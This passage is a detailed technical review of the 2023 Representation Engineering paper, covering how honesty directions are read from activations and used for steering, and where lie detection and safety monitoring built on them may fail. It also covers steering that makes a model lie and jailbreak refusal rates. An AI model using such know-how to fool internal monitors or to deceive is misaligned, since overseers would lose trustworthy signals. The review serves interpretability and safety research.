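# Representation Engineering (Zou et al., 2023) and how its claims about honesty and steering have held up

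## The October 2023 paper and its method

Representation engineering (RepE) is a set of techniques for reading and altering what happens inside large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. A researcher looks for a pattern in the model's internal numbers that corresponds to a concept such as honesty. The researcher can then watch for that pattern while the model writes, or strengthen or weaken it to change the text. AI safety researchers took an interest because a reliable reading of a model's internals might show whether a false statement is a lie or a mistake.

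*Representation Engineering* (Zou et al., 2023), released in October, gave the area its name, abbreviated as RepE. Andy Zou, the first of the 21 authors, and Dan Hendrycks, the last, both worked at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation. The paper contrasts RepE with mechanistic interpretability, whose researchers work "bottom-up", tracing single neurons and the circuits that join them to try to explain the whole network. RepE is "top-down" and starts from patterns across large populations of neurons without tracing the circuits, much as a psychologist can study memory without tracing neurotransmitters. Zou and colleagues thought circuits alone were unlikely ever to explain a network fully, but they wanted both kinds of research to continue.

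### Activations and directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the list, and the model predicts the next token from the final list. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation, and it is a vector, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

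RepE rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept may correspond to a direction in the model's activation space. In the simplest case, the activation shifts along one line as a text becomes more honest, whatever the text is about. *An Introduction to Representation Engineering* counts successful steering as evidence for the hypothesis, because if adding a direction to the activations brings out the concept, the model presumably represents the concept along that direction. Failing to find a direction is much weaker evidence against the hypothesis, since the method may have missed one that exists.

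### Linear artificial tomography

The paper's procedure for finding a direction is linear artificial tomography (LAT), a name borrowed from brain scanning. It has three steps.

The first step is to design a prompt that brings out the concept. Zou and colleagues use one template for concepts and another for functions, meaning things the model does, such as lying or following instructions. To find truthfulness as a concept, they show the model a question with an answer, tell it to consider how truthful the answer is, and end the prompt with the words "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". The answers vary in truthfulness and don't need to be labeled. In a test on how pleasant various situations are, accuracy fell sharply when they gave the model the scenarios without the template.

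For honesty as a function, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person making statements about the world. In both versions, the model's reply is the same true statement, taken from an existing dataset. The two versions differ only in the instruction, and the model doesn't lie in either, so LAT finds a direction that separates the two instructions. Only experiments can show whether the same direction also marks lies that a model tells without such an instruction.

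The second step is to choose which token's activation to record. For a concept, the default is the last token of the template, just before the model would give its verdict. The token for the concept word also works, and in the paper's test it did best in the middle layers. For a function, Zou et al. record the activation at every token of the reply, reasoning that the model has to be honest or dishonest throughout.

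In the third step, LAT takes pairs of activations, subtracts one from the other, scales each difference to the same length and runs principal component analysis (PCA) on the results. PCA subtracts the average from a set of points and then finds the direction along which they spread out most. That direction, the first principal component, is the reading vector. Between 5 and 128 pairs are usually enough. To score a new text, one takes the dot product of its activation *h* with the reading vector *v*:

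score = *h* · *v* = *h*₁*v*₁ + *h*₂*v*₂ + …

A higher score means more of the concept, provided that *v* points the right way.

### A two-dimensional example

PCA subtracts the average from its inputs, which can remove a shift that all the honest-minus-dishonest differences share. Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and four of these differences are (2, 1), (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, −1). All four share a shift of 2 along the first axis, which is the natural candidate for honesty. The second coordinate goes up in two pairs and down in the other two, so it reflects something else, perhaps the topic.

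The average of the four is (2, 0), which is the part the pairs have in common. PCA subtracts this average, leaving (0, 1), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, −1). All the remaining spread lies along the second axis, so PCA returns that axis.

Zou and colleagues avoid this by flipping the sign of every other difference before the analysis. The four differences become (−2, −1), (2, 1), (−2, 1) and (2, −1). Their average is (0, 0), so subtracting it changes nothing. The spread (the mean of the squares) is now 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, so PCA returns the first axis. For concepts, LAT can pair the stimuli at random, which randomizes the signs without a separate flipping step.

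The repair works only when the shared shift is larger than the other variation. With differences of (1, 2), (1, 2), (1, −2) and (1, −2), the same flipping gives a spread of 1 along the first axis and 4 along the second, so PCA again picks the wrong axis. The plain average, (1, 0), still points along the first axis. Zou and colleagues report a failure of this sort. With so few examples in so many dimensions, a small fraction of runs scored far below the average because the first component had captured some superficial feature of the sample.

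PCA finds an axis but doesn't determine its sign. (1, 0) and (−1, 0) describe the same line, and *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, notes that both are valid answers to PCA. Choosing between them requires labelled examples. If a known honest text has the activation (3, 0.5) and a known dishonest one has (1, 0.5), then (1, 0) scores them 3 and 1 while (−1, 0) scores them −3 and −1, so we keep (1, 0), which gives the honest text the higher score. The code in panda-guard's *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.repe_utils.rep_readers* (2024), adapted from the code released with *Representation Engineering*, does much the same. It checks whether the correct option in each labelled set tends to get the highest score or the lowest, and sets the sign to match. *Representation Engineering* describes LAT as unsupervised, which is true of the search for the axis, but choosing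 the sign requires labels. For honesty, this takes little extra work because whoever wrote the prompts already knows which half of each pair was the honest one.

Later work has treated the averaging problem as a reason to skip PCA and use the mean difference instead, which is the average activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) considers the ideal case in which every pair differs by the same vector. The mean difference then recovers that vector exactly, while PCA on the differences finds no direction because the differences don't vary. This objection holds for PCA without the sign flips, but with them PCA would recover the direction in this case too.

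Not everyone who uses PCA flips the signs, and the problem does occur in practice. In *Two bugs in repeng*, the blogger bamdad tested a popular steering library by holding the positive prompt fixed and varying only the negative ones. At every layer, the resulting direction was identical to the main axis of variation among the negative prompts and contained nothing of the intended concept. *HeadEdit* (2026) reports a milder case with a related method that keeps eight components instead of one. On a task about when to call external tools, the eight centred components captured 79.6% of the mean direction in a Gemma model but only 43.0% in a Llama model, which made steering the Llama model less effective.

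### Three means of control

Reading a direction shows only that it correlates with the concept. To find out whether the direction affects behaviour, a researcher has to change it, which is called steering. Zou and colleagues propose three ways to do this.

The simplest uses the reading vector. While the model runs, one alters the activation at chosen layers by one of three operations. With *v* = (1, 0), they act as follows on the activation (3, 0.5) and on its opposite number on the other side of zero, (−3, 0.5):

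| Operation | Formula | (3, 0.5) becomes | (−3, 0.5) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | *h* + *v* | (4, 0.5) | (−2, 0.5) |
| Piecewise addition | *h* + sign(*h* · *v*) *v* | (4, 0.5) | (−4, 0.5) |
| Projection | *h* − (*h* · *v* / ‖*v*‖²) *v* | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |

Adding *v* shifts every activation in the same direction, and subtracting it shifts them the opposite way. Piecewise addition amplifies whatever component along *v* an activation already has, and projection removes that component. In practice, a coefficient on *v* sets the strength.

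Zou and colleagues tested piecewise addition on harmful requests. They had found a harmfulness direction in Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, and worried that simply adding it would make the model treat every request as harmful. Under a hand-written jailbreak (a prompt meant to get round a model's safety training), the unaltered model refused 65% of harmful requests. Plain addition raised this to 78% and piecewise addition to 84%, a modest further gain, while the model still answered 95% and 96% of harmless requests, respectively.

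A reading vector adds almost no computation at run time, because it is computed once and then applied with a single vector operation at each chosen layer. Its weakness is that it is the same for every input. The second means of control, the contrast vector, is recomputed for each input. The model processes the input under two opposite prompts, such as "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer", and the contrast vector is the difference between the two activations. Suppose the input with activation (3, 0.5) gives (4, 1) under the first prompt and (2, 0) under the second. The contrast vector is (2, 1), and adding it with a coefficient of 0.25, the value in the paper's honesty experiments, gives (3.5, 0.75). The second coordinate changes too, because the contrast vector includes every difference the two prompts produce for this input.

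When editing several layers, Zou et al. start with the earliest, recompute the contrast vector for the next, and continue upward. They do this because a change in an early layer alters all the later ones, so contrast vectors computed in advance no longer fit. They say the extra passes bring the total to over three times the usual computation.

Low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA) moves that cost into training. It leaves the model's original weights alone and trains small matrices added to them, called adapters. "Low-rank" means that each adapter is the product of two thin matrices, which keeps down the number of values to learn. Training repeats these steps over ordinary pairs of instructions and responses:

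1. Write the pair in three versions: a neutral one, one with the truthful prompt and one with the untruthful prompt.
2. Run the original model on the two opposite versions and subtract, which gives a contrast vector *c* at each target layer.
3. Run the original model on the neutral version to get *h*, and set the target *t* = *h* + α*c* + β*v*, where *v* is an optional reading vector.
4. Run the model with its adapters on the neutral version to get *h*′, and adjust the adapters to shrink the loss ‖*m*(*h*′ − *t*)‖₂, summed over the target layers. The mask *m* drops the positions before the response.

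For honesty, the authors set α to 5 and β to 0. In the example, this makes the target (3, 0.5) + 5 × (2, 1) = (13, 5.5). Before training, the adapters have no effect, so *h*′ is (3, 0.5) and the loss starts at the distance between the two points, about 11.2. Training took 40 to 80 steps. The adapters can then be merged into the weights so that the model runs at its normal speed.

LoRRA's honesty training set β to 0, so it did not use LAT's reading vector. Contrast vectors do not involve PCA either. These two methods produced the paper's largest steering gains on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, so those gains are not evidence that LAT had found the right direction.

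The practice of adding vectors to activations predates the October 2023 paper. Earlier that year, Alex Turner and colleagues had steered GPT-2-XL with activation addition, or ActAdd. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) summarises the method as subtracting the activations of a single pair of prompts and adding the result at one token position. The name "control vector" spread in early 2024 through *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*, a blog post by Theia Vogel (vgel) that came with repeng, the library bamdad later tested. The name then spread from the post to llama.cpp's *cvector-generator*, a tool for people who run models on their own computers, and to academic papers such as one by Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich on reasoning.

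### The standard of evidence

Zou and colleagues were clear that a high score from LAT shows correlation and no more. They list four kinds of experiment for judging a direction:

- **Correlation:** the direction predicts the concept, on familiar data and on new kinds of data.
- **Manipulation:** strengthening or suppressing it changes behaviour compared with a baseline, which makes the link causal.
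- **Termination:** removing it damages performance, which suggests the model needs it.
- **Recovery:** after the concept has been removed completely, putting the direction back restores performance, which suggests it is sufficient.

"Representation Engineering" applies this scheme most fully to utility, roughly how pleasant a situation is for the person in it. It uses pairs of scenarios to compare five methods of extracting directions from LLaMA-2-Chat-13B. Logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear classifier on labelled data, gave the most accurate predictions, but steering with its direction changed the model's text little or not at all. A direction made by subtracting the activation for "Hate" from that for "Love" predicted and steered well, but removing it caused no noticeable drop in accuracy. PCA did respectably on all three tests, and the mean difference, which needs labels,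 did best.

This is good evidence that the different kinds of experiment can give different results, and that accuracy alone is a poor guide to what a direction does. It also counts a little against PCA, the paper's default method, since the simpler method did better. The comparison covers three of the four kinds of experiment, leaving out recovery. Elsewhere the paper relies mainly on correlation and manipulation, sometimes with a careful baseline. In one test, Zou and colleagues subtracted a direction for memorised text while a model completed famous quotations. Exact completions fell from 89.3% to 47.6%, but only to 85.4% with a shuffled version of the same vector.

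## The paper's evidence on truthfulness and its comparison with CCS

Zou and colleagues tested their claims about truth mainly on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions in 38 categories from Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022). The questions are about common misconceptions, so a model that imitates human text tends to repeat them. In the multiple-choice version known as MC1, each question has one correct answer and usually four or five wrong ones, so random guessing gets roughly 20% right.

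### Three ways of scoring the same questions

The standard procedure separately computes the probability the model gives each answer as a reply to the question. The most probable answer counts as the model's choice.

Zou and colleagues also asked the model directly to rate an answer's truthfulness, using one of seven phrases from "Very low" to "Very high", which stand for evenly spaced values from −1 to 1. The score is the average of these values, weighted by the probability the model gives each phrase. If the model gives "High" (0.67) a probability of 0.6 and "Neutral" (0) a probability of 0.4, the answer scores 0.4.

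LAT takes its score from the activations instead. Zou et al. ran it with three sets of example answers. The first had 50 examples from ARC-Challenge, a collection of school science questions. The second had five examples written by LLaMA-2-Chat-13B. The third had six sample questions from TruthfulQA's original code, and the same model added a false answer to each. In every case, Zou et al. used a few labelled examples to choose LAT's sign and the layer to read.

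The table gives the percentage of MC1 questions each method got right for three sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat, an open chat model (7B means seven billion parameters). The ± figures are standard deviations over 15 runs.

| Model | Standard | Asking | LAT, science questions | LAT, self-written examples | LAT, sample questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.0 | 32.2 | 55.0 ± 4.0 | 58.9 ± 0.9 | 58.2 ± 1.6 |
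| 13B | 35.9 | 50.3 | 49.6 ± 4.6 | 53.1 ± 1.9 | 54.2 ± 0.8 |
| 70B | 29.9 | 59.2 | 65.9 ± 3.6 | 69.8 ± 0.3 | 69.8 ± 0.9 |

At 70B, LAT beats the standard score by up to 40 points, but asking the model directly already gains 29. At 13B, the two methods are nearly level, and asking does slightly better than LAT with the science questions. The evidence for reading activations is strongest at 7B, where asking adds about 1 point and LAT adds at least 24. This may be because a small model is bad at using a seven-step verbal scale, which LAT doesn't require.

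The agreement between the three sets supports LAT. A direction found with school science questions also sorts answers about popular myths, so it probably isn't a quirk of one dataset. The evidence is weaker for the paper's further conclusion that larger models have better internal models of truth. The scores from asking rise with size, but LAT did worse at 13B than at 7B with all three sets. The choice of layer may be partly responsible. When Zou and colleagues reported the layer that did best on the test itself, the 13B result with the sample questions rose from 54.2% to 64.2%.

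### From an accuracy gap to dishonesty

A model can give a false answer because it has the fact wrong or because it fails to convey what it believes. Zou and colleagues call the second failure dishonesty and attribute most of the low standard scores to it. In their words, the model "knowingly provides answers that deviate from its internal concept of truthfulness". They say larger models may even be less honest, because the score from asking rises with size but the standard score doesn't.

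Part of this argument is sound. The 70B model gets about twice as many questions right when asked to rate the answers, so ignorance can't fully explain its low standard score. But the word "knowingly" needs more evidence. Standard scoring compares the probabilities the model gives to sentences someone else wrote, not anything the model asserts, and those probabilities depend on several things besides belief.

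Answer length can affect the results of the paper's steering experiments on TruthfulQA, because Zou and colleagues add up the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens, which amounts to multiplying the probabilities. Five tokens with a probability of 0.5 each give 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.031, while ten tokens with a probability of 0.6 each give 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006. The short answer scores about five times higher even though each of its tokens is less probable. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) raises this problem with TruthfulQA. It would matter most if true answers tended to be longer, and *Judging by the Cover*, an audit from September 2026, found that they do in a later version of the test.

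TruthfulQA's wrong answers are also often things people commonly say, so a model trained to predict text should give them high probability for that reason alone. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found that models favor popular wrong options whether one scores a single token or the full answer. Zou and colleagues describe repeating misconceptions as intentional deception, but a model that never checked the popular answer against anything it represents as true would get the same score.

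Another difficulty is that LAT's prompt tells the model to consider how truthful an answer is, while the standard prompt does not. The high LAT scores therefore show that the model can form a usable judgement when told to. Neither score measures whether it also forms that judgement during ordinary question answering, which it would have to do to answer against its own judgement. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) had acknowledged the same limit on their own method in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method works only if a model actively evaluates the truth of its input, and they did not know precisely when that happens.

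A similar gap appears on tests where lying is an unlikely explanation. Zou and colleagues compared LAT with few-shot prompting, in which the prompt includes several solved examples, on five ordinary question-answering benchmarks, and LAT had the higher average on all five. The largest single gap was on RACE, a reading-comprehension test, where the 70B LLaMA-2 model scored 52.4% with few-shot prompting and 72.1% with LAT. Whatever causes this gap between the model's outputs and its activations probably also contributes to the gap on TruthfulQA.

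Misleading hints also affect LAT, which counts against the idea that it reads a settled belief. In one experiment, the prompt included a user's guess at the rating, chosen at random. When LAT read the last token, its default, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 53.9% to 37.9% at 7B and from 49.7% to 37.8% at 13B. Accuracy from asking the model fell proportionally less, from 32.2% to 27.3% and from 50.3% to 39.5%, although the paper's summary describes LAT as the more robust method. Default LAT held up better at 70B. When LAT instead read the token "truth" in the template, accuracy barely changed at 13B (56.8% to 56.2%) but fell from 69.5% to 63.1% at 70B.

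A more direct test would read the honesty direction while the model gives a wrong TruthfulQA answer. Zou and colleagues' honesty direction distinguished new examples of the honest and dishonest instructions with over 90% accuracy. Beyond those instructions, they illustrated it on individual dialogues. They report no measurement of it on TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA scores mix knowledge with honesty, and researchers later built the MASK benchmark to separate the two.

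### Steering on TruthfulQA

Zou and colleagues also tried to raise the standard score by steering the two smaller models towards honesty. Gains over the unsteered model are in brackets.

| Model | No steering | ActAdd variant | Reading vector | Contrast vector | LoRRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.0 | 33.7 (+2.7) | 34.1 (+3.1) | 47.9 (+16.9) | 42.3 (+11.3) |
| 13B | 35.9 | 38.8 (+2.9) | 42.4 (+6.5) | 54.0 (+18.1) | 47.5 (+11.6) |

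The paper's headline improvement of 18.1 points comes from using the contrast vector on the 13B model, which takes over three times the usual computation. LoRRA keeps about two thirds of that gain without the extra computation. The fixed reading vector gives a much smaller improvement, and on the 7B model it barely beats the paper's variant of ActAdd.

These results are still notable. Zou and colleagues found that telling the model to be more truthful did not raise the standard score, so the large gains required more than a prompt. The paper's description of the process as fully unsupervised needs a small qualification, because they chose the contrast vector's settings using examples they wrote themselves and LoRRA's stopping point using ARC-Easy, a labelled set of easier science questions. Neither choice used TruthfulQA.

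Representation Engineering treats the narrower gap as further evidence that models can be dishonest. But the steered scores are still summed log-probabilities, and a vector that made long or cautious sentences more probable could raise them too. The paper reports a control with a shuffled or random vector for memorised quotations, but not for this result. LoRRA's honesty training also raised the 13B model's average on ordinary science questions. A general improvement in how the model ranks answers would explain that at least as well as the loss of a tendency to lie.

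The paper does show that steering changes what a model writes. In one example, subtracting the honesty vector leads a model to place the world's highest mountain in the United States. In another, adding the vector restores a true answer even though the prompt tells the model to lie. These examples come closer to testing honesty than a multiple-choice score does, but there are only a handful of them.

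### Contrast-consistent search

The paper also compares LAT with contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in December 2022. CCS looks for a direction that represents truth, using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

It starts from yes-no questions and writes out both answers to each. "Are cats mammals?" becomes one text ending in "Yes" and another ending in "No". CCS records an activation for each text. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" texts and the average "No" activation from all the "No" texts, so that the word itself no longer separates them. Finally it trains a linear probe that turns each activation into a probability that the text is true. If the probabilities for the two texts are *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, training minimises this loss, averaged over all the questions:

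loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. Giving 0.5 to both texts would also make it zero without favoring either answer, so the second term adds a penalty, which is 0.25 in that case. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and probabilities of 1 and 0 give no loss. CCS answers the question by averaging *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻. With 0.9 and 0.2, the average is 0.85, so the answer is "Yes".

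The CCS loss uses no labels, but it can't determine which of the two classes is true, because swapping true and false in a perfect solution gives another perfect solution. Burns and colleagues reported whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy on the test set. Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. They did not test CCS on models that were actively lying.

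Zou and colleagues report the following accuracies, in per cent:

| Task | What it tests | CCS | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | Choosing the likelier cause or effect | 61 | 90 |
| RTE | Whether one text implies another | 82 | 90 |
| BoolQ | Yes-no questions about a passage | 67 | 77 |
| QNLI | Whether a text contains the answer to a question | 68 | 70 |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 52 | 70 |
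| Story Cloze | Choosing the right ending for a story | 86 | 97 |
| Average | | 69 | 82 |

All the figures come from one version of DeBERTa, which is a text encoder, not a chatbot. None of the tasks involves lying or popular misconceptions. The comparison tests general language understanding, so it has little bearing on whether LAT detects dishonesty in a chat model.

The CCS and LAT results also come from different setups, so they don't compare the algorithms alone. Zou and colleagues took the CCS scores from Burns and colleagues, who averaged over about nine prompts per dataset and read the last token of the last layer. For LAT, they used their own templates and read the token that names the concept, such as "plausible". Both methods need labels to fix the sign. On other benchmarks, Zou and colleagues also used labels to choose LAT's layer, and they describe no separate procedure for DeBERTa,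 so LAT may have had that advantage here.

Burns and colleagues had also tried PCA, on the differences between the "Yes" and "No" activations. On the same DeBERTa model, PCA averaged 77.0% over their ten datasets and CCS averaged 78.5%. PCA alone is therefore unlikely to explain LAT's 13-point lead, and the prompt and the token position are more likely causes. The choice of tasks also affects the size of the lead. If CCS averages 78.5% on the ten datasets and 69% on these six, it must average about 92% on the other four, which cover sentiment and topics, so LAT could have gained little there.

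### The most prominent feature

Two months after the RepE paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) argued in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that CCS has no special connection with truth. They first proved that a probe can reach zero CCS loss by tracking any yes-no property of the questions. For example, let *h* be 1 if a question mentions an animal and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h* makes the first term of the loss [*h* − *h*]² = 0. The second term is also 0, because one of the two probabilities is always 0. The probe therefore has zero loss, even though its output doesn't depend on whether the answers are true. The proof doesn't show that training will find such probes.

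A team at Google DeepMind tested CCS and PCA on film reviews that both methods could sort into positive and negative with the Chinchilla-70B model. When the team added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. PCA now sorted the texts by the added word, and so did CCS in many of its 50 runs, which differed only in their random starting points.

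In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character, Alice, and the methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. Farquhar and colleagues concede that the direction the methods found may only mark whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word in the answer. When the prompt only implied Alice's opinion, PCA mostly gave the correct answer, while almost half of the CCS probes predicted her opinion.

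They also tested TruthfulQA. With Chinchilla, accuracy was poor under a plain prompt and improved when the prompt told the model to interpret questions literally. They argue that a method that detects knowledge shouldn't depend on such an instruction. This argument is a little too strong, because the instruction may change what the model works out about the answer, and the effect was less systematic in other models.

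Farquhar and colleagues did not test LAT, and they list the RepE paper among supervised methods. Their PCA experiments used "Yes" and "No" pairs without LAT's templates. Still, the few LAT runs that failed had also picked up a superficial feature, and Zou and colleagues expected LAT to become more accurate if such features were filtered out better.

The labelled examples that LAT uses to choose its sign and layer would expose a direction that tracked "Banana", because it would score near chance on them. They help much less against a direction that tracks what a well-informed person would say. On school science questions, that almost always matches both the truth and what the model believes, so a high score doesn't show which of the three the direction tracks. Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to persist in future unsupervised methods, since a capable model can represent many people's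 beliefs besides its own.

### Weaknesses in TruthfulQA

In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner, who had helped develop ActAdd, showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% on MC1 without seeing the question. Only one option can be correct, so if two options mean the same thing, both must be wrong. The option least like the others is also often the right one. Turner's working version, which used a language model to compare the options, got about two thirds right.

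Stephanie Lin, James Chua and Owain Evans replied the same month in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*. They explained that the original MC1 scored each answer separately, and that the shortcut arises when testers show a model all the options at once, which later became common. They released a new version with one true and one false answer per question, matched in format and length where possible. Nearly all models scored higher on it than on the old version, so Lin and colleagues concluded that models had probably not exploited the shortcut much. This is weak evidence, because guessing gets 50% on the new version and about 20% on the old.

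Turner's criticism does not apply to the RepE paper's scores. The standard method, asking the model, LAT and the steering experiments all use one answer at a time, so the model has no other options to compare. The decision tree's 79.6% is therefore not a valid baseline for LAT's 69.8%.

*Judging by the Cover* describes a problem that could affect them. Its classifier uses six surface features of a single answer, including its length, its hedging and whether it opens with a negation. On the new two-answer version, the classifier told true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time without the question. 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

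That figure doesn't carry over directly to the RepE results, because the audit trained its classifier on TruthfulQA's own answers, while LAT's examples came from elsewhere, and MC1 has more wrong answers per question. But a LAT direction that partly tracked caution or denial would still gain from these cues. Summing log-probabilities gives true answers lower scores because they are longer. The same flaw could therefore lower the standard score and raise LAT's, widening the gap that Zou and colleagues attribute to dishonesty.

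The size of this effect is unclear. The audit's cleaned version keeps 476 of the 790 pairs, and the six features give only 52.2% accuracy on it. The ranking of fourteen open models barely changed after the cleaning, so the cues seem to have little influence on which model scores higher. They could still favour one scoring method over another, and running standard scoring, asking and LAT on the cleaned pairs would help show whether they do.

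## Reading honesty from late 2023 to 2026: ordinary probes and lie detection

In early 2024, the blogger Scott Alexander praised the RepE paper in the essay *The Road To Honest AI*. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in *On Scott Alexander's description of Representation Engineering* that the essay overstated how much the results added to existing methods. Linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on labelled activations, were already well known, and Greenblatt expected one to read honesty about as well as LAT does. A probe might need more examples, but that didn't seem to Greenblatt like a serious obstacle.

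### Is LAT more than a linear probe?

Greenblatt also saw little practical advantage in LAT being "unsupervised". LAT picks out whatever varies most among its examples, so the researcher has to assemble examples that differ mainly in the target concept, which Greenblatt considered close to labelling them. Still, Greenblatt credited the paper with presenting a clear framework, combining reading and control, and showing in more cases than CCS had that labels aren't always necessary.

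Andy Zou answered a similar criticism in an online discussion with Fabien Roger, another AI safety researcher. Zou agreed that probes fall under RepE but thought that equating them with LAT was an oversimplification. In Zou's experience, ordinary probes often generalise poorly to new data and fail to control the model. Zou also attributed part of LAT's success to careful choice of the prompt and the token to read.

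Roger replied that monitoring mostly requires a direction that correlates with bad behaviour. LAT did worse at this than an ordinary probe on familiar data, and it was unclear whether it did better on new data. Roger argued that if a direction's causal effect on the model is a sign that it generalises better, the mean difference dominates LAT. Roger also counted the mean difference as an ordinary probe, because logistic regression with a strong enough penalty on large weights gives the same direction.

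### The utility experiment

Both sides cited the paper's experiment on utility, in which logistic regression read utility best but barely steered the model, while the mean difference did best overall. To test steering, Zou and colleagues cut 250 scenarios off halfway and had the model continue each one for 40 tokens, once with the direction added and once with it subtracted. A direction succeeded if a separate sentiment classifier rated the continuation with the direction added as more positive.

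A direction can be useful for detecting honesty but bad for steering it. Suppose an activation has two numbers. Honesty adds 1 to the first number and dishonesty subtracts 1 from it, while the topic of the text either adds 3 to both numbers or subtracts 3 from both.

| Text | Activation | Score along (2, 0) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, topic A | (4, 3) | 8 | 1 |
| Honest, topic B | (−2, −3) | −4 | 1 |
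| Dishonest, topic A | (2, 3) | 4 | −1 |
| Dishonest, topic B | (−4, −3) | −8 | −1 |

The mean difference, (2, 0), scores the dishonest text on topic A above the honest text on topic B because the score also depends on topic. A classifier trained to separate honest from dishonest texts as cleanly as possible gives (1, −1), which cancels the effect of topic and sorts all four texts correctly. The mean difference works better for steering. Adding (2, 0) to the dishonest activation (2, 3) gives (4, 3), the honest activation on the same topic. Adding (1, −1) gives (3, 2), which matches none of the texts.

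Shashwat Goel, a RepE co-author, later commented that linear probes classify very well but mostly fit spurious correlations, features that happen to accompany the concept in the training data. Goel recommended the mean difference for both reading and steering. Goel may be right about the correlations, but a probe's failure to steer doesn't prove that it fit them. For example, the direction (1, −1) steers badly even though it relies on no spurious feature.

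The experiment supports Greenblatt on reading and Zou on control, but it supports Roger most, since the mean difference beat PCA overall. It is weak evidence about generalisation, because the test scenarios came from the same dataset as the training ones. It also can't test Zou's point about prompts and tokens, because all five methods were variants of LAT that differed in the last step. Greenblatt cautioned against concluding much from a single experiment, and this one covers one concept in one model. A direction that merely made the text more cheerful would also score well on its steering test.

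### Which probes generalise

*How well do truth probes generalise* (2024) tested eight methods, including LAT, on LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, the model from the utility experiment. Its author trained about 1,500 probes on 18 datasets, tested each probe on the other datasets, and compared its accuracy with the accuracy a probe trained directly on the new dataset could reach. In the middle and later layers, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80% of that accuracy. The best probe used the mean difference and recovered 92.8%. Linear discriminant analysis, which corrects the mean difference for interference much as (1, −1) does in the example, did better than the mean difference on the dataset it was trained on but worse on new ones. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2024) also found that the mean difference generalised better than other probes and had more influence on the model's output.

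These results favour Roger and Goel, but other studies favour logistic regression. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023), researchers fine-tuned models to make systematic errors in certain contexts, then tried to recover the right answers from the activations. Logistic regression on pairs of opposite answers worked best, closing 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than the training ones. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compared the mean difference, linear discriminant analysis and logistic regression on several kinds of true and false statement, and chose logistic regression for its performance across them.

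So Zou's claim that ordinary probes often generalise poorly holds for some probes and datasets, but not in general. None of these studies found LAT to be the best method for reading honesty.

### The paper's lie detector

Most of these tests ask whether a statement is true, not whether the model is lying.

Zou and colleagues built their lie detector from the honesty direction. For each token of the model's reply, they added up the honesty scores from the middle 20 layers and reversed the sign. The direction's accuracy of over 90% was for identifying which instruction the model had received, not for catching lies.

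For lies the model was not instructed to tell, the paper relies on illustrated scenarios. Vicuna-33B-Uncensored admits to copying homework in one and denies having killed someone in another, and the denial shows visibly more "dishonest" activity over the first 40 tokens. In a longer scenario, the model gives its grade as a D-minus, apparently honestly. It had assigned 39.8% probability to D and 37.3% to C. Zou and colleagues read this as a potential for dishonesty, but ordinary uncertainty about the next token would look the same.

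The detector also fired when the model only talked about lying, for instance on the words "say that I did better". A similar detector for immorality fired on "use the gun" in harmless text. Zou and colleagues acknowledged that this complicates lie detection and left a full evaluation to later research.

Greenblatt's explanation for this sort of behaviour is that a direction that reads honesty may track whether the model represents the text as containing lies. Steering along it may then work by making the model treat the earlier text as containing lies, so that it continues with more lies. A safety monitor needs to detect whether the model is about to lie, which is a different property. A direction that tracks lies in the text could flag a model that is accurately summarising a fraud trial and miss one that is about to tell its first lie in a conversation.

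Given the training examples, the direction could also track whether the situation calls for lying. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B label statements "True" or "False" under a truthful, a neutral or a deceptive instruction. The models' activations were similar under the truthful and neutral instructions, but the deceptive instruction shifted them markedly, mostly in the early and middle layers.

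Long and colleagues used logistic regression and a related probe, rather than LAT, to predict which word the model would output. Both probes worked under all three instructions. Predicting the word is not lie detection, because an upcoming "False" could be an honest verdict on a false statement or a lie about a true one. PCA on the raw activations separated true from false statements about cities but not more varied claims, where differences in wording dominated. LAT's paired differences remove some of that variation, so this result suggests that LAT might have the same problem but doesn't show that it does.

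### A closer test of the detector

Levy (2024), *Is This Lie Detector Really Just a Lie Detector?*, is the later study closest to the paper's detector. Levy used PCA on the same kind of instructed pairs, drawn from the same dataset of facts, but learned a weight for each layer instead of treating them equally. The main model was Mistral-7B, so the study tests LAT on a new model rather than repeating the paper's experiment.

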